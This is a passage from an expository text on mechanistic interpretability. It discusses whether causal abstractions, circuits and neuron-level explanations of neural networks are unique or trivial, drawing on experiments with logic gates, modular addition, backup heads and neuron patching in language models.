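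Nearly all the computation here happens in constructing the alignment map, because whoever constructs it has to run the algorithm to decide where each swap should lead. The network contributes only a distinct pattern for each input and some way of producing each answer.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, and it doesn't show that training can find the map. Sutter and colleagues ran experiments to investigate whether it can.

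### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task, and it answered more than 99% of questions correctly. They then tried to align it with several algorithms, using the neurons as they were, a linear map, or a non-linear map (a small reversible neural network).

With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which looked like evidence that the network compares the pairs early and then combines the results. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so that evidence disappeared.

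The experiments also included networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives correct answers. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough.

The algorithm that copies the first object scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network was probably too small to store the complicated map this algorithm needs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on 1.28 million examples, its accuracy stayed below 55% even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, its accuracy on them rose above 99%, apparently because it could memorize that many arbitrary cases. The network being explained doesn't seem to have lost information about the first object, since they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the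 same activations.

Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiment used indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later continues "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. They tested it on four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes.

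The largest model began to get the task right around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers became enough later in training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score means very little. A similar dispute arose over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it. Researchers suggested measuring how much a probe can memorize, or weighing its accuracy against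 its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution.

Another experiment is better evidence for linear maps. Let P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs of objects matches. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, each network's own algorithm fitted that layer almost perfectly, while the other algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly.

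So linear maps can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. But Sutter and colleagues had trained these networks to keep each variable in its own block of neurons, where a linear map would easily find it. The experiment doesn't show whether normally trained networks store their variables linearly.

### Rocks that run programs

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised a version of this problem when they argued that simple definitions of computation are too easy to satisfy. A program goes through a series of states, and so does a rock as it warms up and cools down. If we pair the rock's first state with the program's first, its second with the program's second, and so on, the rock's history matches the program's. If that is all it takes to run a program, a rock runs every program, and we learn almost nothing about a brain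 by saying that it runs a particular one.

David Chalmers replied that this standard is too weak because it covers only what actually happened. A system that really runs a program would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different. It must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the corresponding ways.

The theorem shows that meeting Chalmers's demands doesn't prevent triviality. Causal abstraction seems to satisfy them, since interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

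Someone who had the alignment map from the theorem could use it to make the network answer as if B₂ had changed, for any pair of inputs, whereas pairing a rock's states with a program's doesn't help anyone control the rock.

### An implementation can be real and still explain little

Because the map gives this control, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the network really implements the algorithm. Like Woodward, they understand causal explanation in terms of control and what would happen if things were different. The map also lets us change one variable without changing the others.

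They give an example that challenges this view. A circuit computes the answer to the equality task in a single step from all four objects, and separately records whether the first pair matches. It never compares the second pair on its own, but we can still recover B₂, whether the second pair matches, from these two results. The second pair matches when the answer is yes and the first pair matches, or when the answer is no and the first pair doesn't match. With the right translation, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But the interventions are awkward, because setting B₁ requires replacing the rule that computes the answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

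Many people would deny that this circuit compares the second pair. Geiger and colleagues think their real objection is to the quality of the explanation. The circuit implements the algorithm, but the algorithm may be a poor explanation of the circuit's behavior.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that we could ask for more than a causal abstraction if we wanted to explain only a fixed set of answers from a network that would never change. But we usually also want to know how the network will handle untested inputs and what it will do after further training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An arbitrary mapping that works for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

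The best evidence for this reply comes from another experiment by Sutter and colleagues. In their main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new, but the same names could appear in training and testing. When they tested the maps on entirely different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one fairly accurate. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, which the original accuracy scores had not done.

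Reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for all the algorithms except the one that copies the first object, even on untrained language models. Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard the arbitrary maps are to find, but their statement that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them is true only of that one algorithm. We therefore can't count on bad maps being too complicated to learn, so tests on new kinds of input are essential.

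It is less clear whether such tests can distinguish between two algorithms for the same network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, non-linear maps made both algorithms fit on held-out examples, but those examples were of the same kind as the training examples. A new kind of object might have revealed which algorithm was wrong, but only through the effects of swaps, because the two algorithms give the same answer when nobody intervenes.

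### Is this just stability?

Predicting what a network will do after further training depends partly on stability. The map constructed in the proof depends on what the later layers do with each pattern of activations, as does W, the variable for any state of a layer that leads to "Scar". Fine-tuning those layers would therefore probably disrupt the map. The theorem would provide a new map if the retrained network still solved the task, but needing a new map after every change is what we would expect of an unstable relation.

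The map in the proof covers every input on the list, which could include every possible text, so it can hold for every prompt. But nobody could work out the whole map from a sample of prompts. A map fitted to 1,000 examples may fail on the next one, even though a map that works for every input exists.

To generalize, the correspondence between algorithm and network therefore has to be stable and also regular enough for us to infer it from a limited number of cases. Geiger and colleagues connect this regularity with simplicity. Researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is some evidence that neural networks also learn compact solutions. If a network has learned such a solution, an algorithm that describes it should help us predict what the network does in other cases.

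This could even favor an algorithm with a slightly lower score. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could get a perfect fit by adding an exception for that pair to the algorithm. But Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm might be the better explanation, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake and may be more useful for prediction.

### Whether generalization favors linear maps

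Geiger and colleagues think this argument partly supports linear maps. A correspondence is more likely to extend to new inputs if it reflects how the network uses information. Layers typically begin by taking weighted sums of activations, so they can easily read a variable stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as checking whether a price falls within a range when the currency has changed.

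But in the experiment with new names, the non-linear map was more accurate than the linear one on the trained model, so it was the better choice there for predicting new cases. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences also clearly store information non-linearly, using the direction of a pattern to represent a symbol and its size to represent the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps may miss less in practice than this example suggests.

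Linear maps can also give false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can fit variables that a model doesn't use. In the earlier experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Linear maps are a sensible place to start, but the argument from generalization supports whichever map predicts new cases best, and that may vary between networks.

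### The parallel with unrestricted variables

The theorem resembles Franklin-Hall's dilemma about proportionality, except that the freedom is mostly in the choice of alignment map rather than the choice of variables. In both cases, something other than the test has to limit which choices are allowed.

But the two problems produce nearly opposite kinds of bad explanation. W leaves out almost everything about how the model gets its answer. The alignment map in the theorem is invertible, so it loses no information, and the algorithm fitted with it can be as detailed as we like. We risk mistaking those details for how the network works.

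Woodward's rule that separate variables must be able to vary independently does little to rule out the map constructed in the theorem. We can set each of the map's coordinates without changing the others, so the map satisfies the rule. Without intervention, however, all the coordinates encode the same input and always change together, so every swap that mixes two inputs creates activations that no input produces.

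In the hand-built network, by contrast, swapping the neurons for the second pair puts the first layer in exactly the state it would reach given the base's first pair and the source's second pair. If we allowed only swaps that lead to states the network can reach by itself, we would exclude the map in the proof and keep the one for the hand-built network. This rule is close to Weber's idea of a normal intervention. Applied strictly, it might also exclude good maps for trained networks, where a swap can easily produce a state slightly unlike any the network normally reaches.

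Tests on new inputs can expose an overfitted map, but they don't rule out near-empty explanations. For example, an algorithm might have a single intermediate variable, "the answer", which it computes in one step and then outputs. If we copy all the activations in a language model's final layer from one run to another, the second run will always give the first run's answer. This works for any prompt and needs no special alignment map. It would also work after further training, because the copied activations would still produce whatever answer the retrained model gave in the first run. The algorithm therefore generalizes perfectly but doesn't explain how the model works out its answer.

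## Small networks in which rival explanations can be counted

An unrestricted alignment map can fit almost any algorithm to a network, but researchers rarely allow that much freedom. We can count the explanations that pass under stricter rules only if the network is small enough to list every candidate. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logic gates.

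### Counting explanations of a logic gate

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, so two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

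One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterward. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible subnetworks, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1". A label was acceptable if some cutoff separated the neuron's activations on inputs where the gate gives 1 from those on inputs where it gives 0. The circuits had 45,543 acceptable sets of labels in total, an average of about 536 each.

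The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons, or groups of neurons, that matched each formula's intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations under the first strategy and 8 under the second. With five neurons per layer, it had 910,000 under the first and 3,700 under the second. The counts for the first strategy are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

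Networks trained to a much lower error had only slightly fewer matching algorithms. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations more clearly, though only up to about four gates. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

### Why there are so many

These totals count some explanations more than once. In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas up to a certain length and found four that fitted, with 12 alignments in total. One formula means "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another means "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". Both align with the same neurons, but a neuron labeled "at least one" under the first is labeled "neither" under the second. The predicted result of every swap is the same under both, so they are one explanation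 in two notations. The other two formulas pair up in the same way, which leaves two algorithms and six alignments.

The remaining differences between the algorithms are real. Either of two neurons can check for "at least one", and the longer algorithm does the check in both. Always choosing the shorter algorithm would discard this information about the network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra part.

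Other rival explanations remain because nobody ran the experiment that would distinguish them. In one circuit, the output neuron takes input from two neurons, P and Q. One set of labels describes the output as "not P", and another describes it as "Q and not P". The two descriptions differ only when P and Q are both off, which never happens on any of the four possible inputs. A researcher could switch both off and see which description is right, but the labeling test only used activations from ordinary runs.

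A badly chosen grain is a third source of rival explanations. One neuron in the same circuit counts as "not both" if the cutoff is −0.003 and as "neither" if the cutoff is 0.321. The neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. It has at least three levels of activity, but the method allows only two.

Proportionality and specificity can help here. Suppose an experimenter sets the two inputs at random, and we describe them by "not both", by "neither", or by how many of them are 1. The number of 1s has a specificity of 1 to the network's answer and a proportionality of 0.67. Each of the gates scores only 0.31 and 0.21. The two gates tie, and both lose to a finer description that wasn't among the candidates. (These scores compare descriptions of the inputs. To score the neuron as a cause, we would have to set its activation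 directly.)

If two neurons give the same results, neither score can show which one holds "at least one". Stability might, if one alignment survived further training and the other didn't, but Méloux and colleagues counted explanations without following individual ones through training. They found that adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. So noise doesn't make the explanation unique, though it may still help show which explanations are robust.

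Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but leave open whether we need one. If we only want to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. If we want to know how it really works, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify leaving any part out. They also consider that no test may be enough. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

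### The clock and the pizza

Logic gates have so few possible inputs and outputs that many algorithms are hard to tell apart. Modular addition has more of both. It is ordinary addition that wraps around at a number called the modulus. On a clock, for example, the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Networks trained on this task usually learn to place the numbers around a circle, and researchers have proposed two accounts of what the networks do next.

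Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first algorithm, called the "clock", in 2023. Adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock shows how it works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to use a different algorithm, which they called "pizza". The network takes the midpoint between the two points, which is inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, a short way from the center. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is at 195 degrees, near the edge. Both midpoints are on the same line through the center, as are those of all other pairs that add up to 1. The network only has to work out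 which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this without multiplying.

The two algorithms give different logits. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, the logit for a candidate answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. It makes the pizza algorithm less decisive the farther apart the two numbers are on the circle:

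| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its center and every answer gets the same score. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that pairs on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

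Using a modulus of 59, Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gave both numbers the same weight. In the constant-attention network, the logit for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula for 75%. The network answered 33% of questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three. The ordinary network's logits depended much less on the distance, as the clock formula implies. Gradually changing attention from constant to ordinary produced a fairly sharp switch from the first pattern to the second.

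These two accounts didn't cover everything the networks learned. The vectors a network uses to represent the numbers, called embeddings, were cleanly circular in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%.

### One procedure behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure. The paper compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

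A network can't do exactly this when the modulus is a prime number such as 59 or 67, because a prime has no smaller factors to divide by. But it can do something close. Consider a neuron whose response is a wave that repeats 11 times between 0 and 66. With a modulus of 66, the wave has the same height at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, so the neuron responds to a number's remainder when divided by 6. With a modulus of 67, the multiples of 6 no longer line up perfectly, and the response falls from 1 at 0 to 0.98 at 12 and 0.89 at 30. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset. (A coset, here, is a set of numbers with the same remainder.)

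Each wave indicates the right answer only roughly, and the network adds the waves together. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used circles with frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, where the frequency is the number of places around the circle from one number to the next. If we ignore the pizza factor, the first circle alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and a wrong answer 20 places away a score of 0.99. With all three circles, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, even if the frequencies are random.

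They tested this on networks with one to four layers, including transformers with constant and ordinary attention and multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted, for both prime and composite moduli. One exception was a perceptron with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned nearly every possible frequency. They also replaced the neurons with fitted waves to see whether the network still worked. Simple waves were enough to keep accuracy at 100% in every layer of the perceptrons, but they were enough only in the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers needed an extra term that depends on the sum of the two inputs.

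The theorem that neurons respond only to approximate cosets is weak evidence for the abstract procedure. An approximate coset can be large, and a wave centered on zero is positive for about half of all numbers, so any neuron with a wavelike response satisfies the theorem. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple because of how they define "approximate coset". The better evidence is that the neurons are wavelike and that the number of frequencies grows as predicted. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 also favored frequencies that give exact cosets, as we would expect if they were doing something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

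### Later replies

McCracken and colleagues allowed that clocks and pizzas might be different implementations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, argues that they aren't. The team trained 703 networks of each of four types and examined all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. Ordinary and constant attention both produced a filled disc in the first layer after attention, as the pizza account implies, rather than the circle that the clock account implies. The team also found the disc in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

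Their evidence that the two types share an early representation is good, but "the same algorithm" is a stronger claim. When they recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, neither always separated the types, but the distributions still differed clearly. On a measure of whether the network treats its two inputs symmetrically, the gap between networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar pair of network types. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also responded directly to the sum, much as the clock account implies. In networks with more than one layer, a circle often appears in a later layer, so whether a network counts as a clock depends partly on which layer we examine.

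*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used a modulus of 31 and two learning rules, also supports the idea that frequencies are a useful unit of explanation. Keeping a network's strongest frequencies preserved more of its accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing them did more damage. Both results held for every training run and every number of frequencies tested, from 2 to 14.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a neuron acquires its frequency. At the start of training, each neuron contains a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. Each neuron alone gives a noisy answer, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so much of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs.

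Networks trained on other kinds of groups are a harder test of the abstract account. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in these networks too, but so far they rely on earlier work on permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that two earlier accounts of such networks correctly described single neurons but not how they combine. They tested their own account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks that combine permutations of five objects. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for a brute-force check. Their account failed for some of the networks, even though all 100 had learned the same task.

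### Stability against control

The abstract account is the most stable explanation of what networks trained on modular addition do in general. It holds across different random starting points, moduli, depths and types of attention. An explanation that names specific frequencies instead of neurons usually still fails after retraining, because the frequencies a network uses depend on its random starting point.

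*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests a similar pattern outside arithmetic. It argues that copies of a model trained from different starting points learn the same features in different directions. The features line up once we rotate one copy's activations to match another's. If this is right, an explanation in terms of features can hold across copies even if one in terms of individual weights doesn't.

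The abstract account gives much less control over a particular network. To make the network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 give an answer one higher than the correct one, we have to turn its first circle by 18 degrees, its second by 104 and its third by 268. We can't work out these angles just from knowing that the network combines several approximate cosets. We also can't predict which sums will fail if we remove all but one circle, because that requires knowing whether the logits depend on the distance between the two inputs.

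As in the network with two redundant units, proportionality depends on which effect we record. If we record the network's final answer, the sum of the two inputs determines it in any network that has mastered the task, so the distance between them is irrelevant. If we record the exact logits, the distance is still irrelevant in an ideal clock but changes the logits in a pizza, so the sum is realization-insensitive only in the clock.

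An explanation can sometimes give us both stability and control. The abstract account works like a formula with blanks for the frequencies and phases. The formula stays the same when we retrain the network, and we can fill in the blanks for any one copy by measuring its neurons. We can then use the completed formula to work out how far to turn each circle. This is better than either a list of neurons that applies to only one network or a general description that doesn't help us change any of them. It works because the blanks are few and easy to measure, and researchers already knew the mathematics of the task.

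### How far the results carry

When a network does arithmetic with a modulus of 59, researchers can check all 3,481 possible questions and compare its answers with a known formula. Both advantages may disappear in a language model, because nobody can list every prompt it might receive, and most of what it does has no known formula.

Size alone probably doesn't eliminate the problem of multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search, and they contained 3,209 working circuits. Any complete circuit for the network could end in any of these, so if the whole network has a perfect circuit, it has at least 3,209. The researchers did find that networks with several tasks have fewer explanations, which gives some hope for language models, which have many tasks. But the largest network in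 that experiment had only six outputs, and the decline had already leveled off.

Rival circuits may also share a common core, much as the clock and the pizza share a procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested this in the Pythia language models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the connections common to all the circuits recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they recovered only 14%.

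## Redundancy in language models

The search for circuits in logic gates relied on deleting parts of a network and checking whether the rest still worked. This test is harder to interpret in a language model, because the remaining parts can behave differently after a deletion.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, handles indirect object identification (completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to"). They found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and called them name movers. As Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) recount in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, when the team ablated the name movers, other heads that are largely inactive in normal use, called backup heads, took over and restored much of the model's performance.

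### Why ablating one component can mislead

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of every layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers run on the result.

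We might expect the total effect to be larger, since damaging one layer should also deprive later layers of information they need. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers made up part of the loss. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Roughly,

total effect = direct effect − compensation.

Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the drop in the right answer's logit. Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to that logit. Ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.9, because later layers restore the other 2.1. A researcher who ranked layers by the damage from ablation would place this one below a layer that adds 1 and for which later layers don't compensate.

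Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the compensation comes from late MLPs that lower the answer's logit, which the attention layers raise. When researchers ablate an attention layer, these MLPs lower the logit less. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a later MLP subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the attention layer removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 1, even though no other component has replaced the attention layer's contribution. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

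Layers seem to routinely undo part of each other's work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, on ordinary text and without any ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two families that didn't show this pattern, so the pattern probably doesn't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

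Chen and colleagues found an example of redundancy in GPT-2 involving three edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. With every other edge switched off, the model still picked the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing one edge at a time would miss all of them. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

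The three edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them breaks it, and they can't act as backups for one another. Something outside the chain must compensate for the first cut, and it isn't clear why it can't also compensate for the second.

Which explanation of the name-copying behavior does best on all three criteria depends on what we vary. If we vary only the prompt, the backup heads do very little. An explanation that cites just the name movers is then proportional, stable across prompts, and specific, because different names in those heads lead to different answers. If we also ablate heads, the name movers do worse on all three criteria, because the model can give the right name without them. The total that all the heads add to each name's logit is then a better cause, because once it is fixed, it makes no difference which heads supplied it. But this total is so close to the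 output that it explains little about how the model found the name.

### Which neurons change the answer?

Backup heads hide a component's importance. The 18 neurons behind the *Lion King* answer raise the opposite worry, that a group can look more important than its members are. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions like the riddle, called chains, and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on them. Each model got about half the chains right by a clear enough margin to study.

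For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one ("Scar") to the intermediate one ("Simba"). Patching 12 random neurons never did. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one.

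| Model | Chains where all 12 neurons change the answer | Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* chain | Chains where two separate subsets each change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column includes only the chains that the full group could change. In several chains, a single neuron was enough. Yavuz found the separate subsets by comparing logits and didn't check what the models would write after each intervention.

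Disrupting either group was enough to change the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". If the groups were redundant, a researcher would have had to disrupt both. The results show several ways to cause this change, but they don't show that the model has several ways of arriving at "Scar".

Most of the pattern could come from the neurons' effects adding together. Yavuz found that a subset's effect was close to the sum of its neurons' separate effects, though usually somewhat smaller. Suppose "Scar" leads by 3 logits and patching each of the 12 neurons reduces this lead by 0.6. Patching any six neurons is then enough to change the answer, and we can divide the 12 into two separate groups of six. If the lead were 5, we would need to patch nine neurons, and any two groups of nine would overlap.

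We would therefore expect separate subsets to be more common when the model is less confident, and Yavuz's data are consistent with this. Of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, 13 had separate subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and therefore calls this finding exploratory. The chains with small margins could also differ from the rest in some other way.

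In the example with a margin of 3, proportionality favors the number of patched neurons over any particular group of them. If we test all 4,096 subsets equally often, "at least six neurons are patched" scores 1 on both proportionality and specificity. "These six neurons are all patched" scores about 0.01 on both, because many other combinations also change the answer. For real neurons, which have unequal effects, the corresponding cause is whether their combined effect exceeds the margin.

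The list of neurons is only partly stable. When Yavuz reworded a question, the most effective subsets stayed the most effective. On other chains, the same 12 neurons typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 150% to 190% on their own chain. The list can explain one riddle in any wording, but not how the model solves riddles of this kind.

The neurons are only partly specific to the intermediate answer. Patching them lowered the logit for "Scar" and also raised the one for "Simba", as we would expect if they carried information about Simba. But giving them values from an unrelated chain also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in a typical case. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" and doesn't require information about Simba.

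### A large effect without specificity

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities is a clearer case of a cause that lacks specificity. Zeroing 12 neurons had a large effect, but giving them values from other capital questions did almost nothing. The group passed the other checks researchers commonly use. Its neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, it worked on reworded questions, and zeroing it cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, nearly as much as on the original ones. One neuron had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Without the test using other questions' values, a researcher might have concluded that these neurons store facts about capitals.

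The group is a cause of the model's margin, but it works more like a radio's power switch than its tuning dial. Varying the group's activations only within the range they take on different capital questions tells us almost nothing about whether the model will choose Paris or Stockholm, so specificity and proportionality are both near zero for that contrast.

The group, on the other hand, is more stable, because it has much the same effect on every question. But its activations hardly change, which makes it unspecific as well as stable. The lack of specificity should count for more if we want to know why the model chose Paris over Stockholm, since something that is the same for both answers can't explain the difference between them. The group is still a good explanation of what the model needs in order to choose confidently.

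### Circuits that differ in structure but not in use

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies whole circuits, mainly on a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the original five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and from a mixture of all four as a control. With three prompt samples for each of these five conditions and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits. Their search method removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the model's output.

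In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, which only weakly suggests a separate mechanism for rare words. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. Repeating the search within one band changed the circuit far more than changing the band did. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three of a band's circuits, although each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own.

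The researchers then tested whether edges found in only one band were specialized for it. They started with the strict core, the edges common to all five conditions, and added the edges unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. So the edges that looked specialized were useful for copying in general.

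The strict core is a poor guide to what the circuits share because it excludes any edge that even one search happened to miss. That is why it recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

This result would mean little if the test always found circuits interchangeable, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signaled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that six of these relied on different components for each. In all six, the circuits that the same method found for the two rules shared far fewer edges, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.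 The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

### Scoring by nodes or by edges

How well a circuit seems to work also depends on what researchers keep when they test it. Edge-level scoring keeps only the circuit's edges. Node-level scoring, which is more common, keeps every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core was about 12% accurate when scored by edges and about 97% accurate when scored by nodes, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

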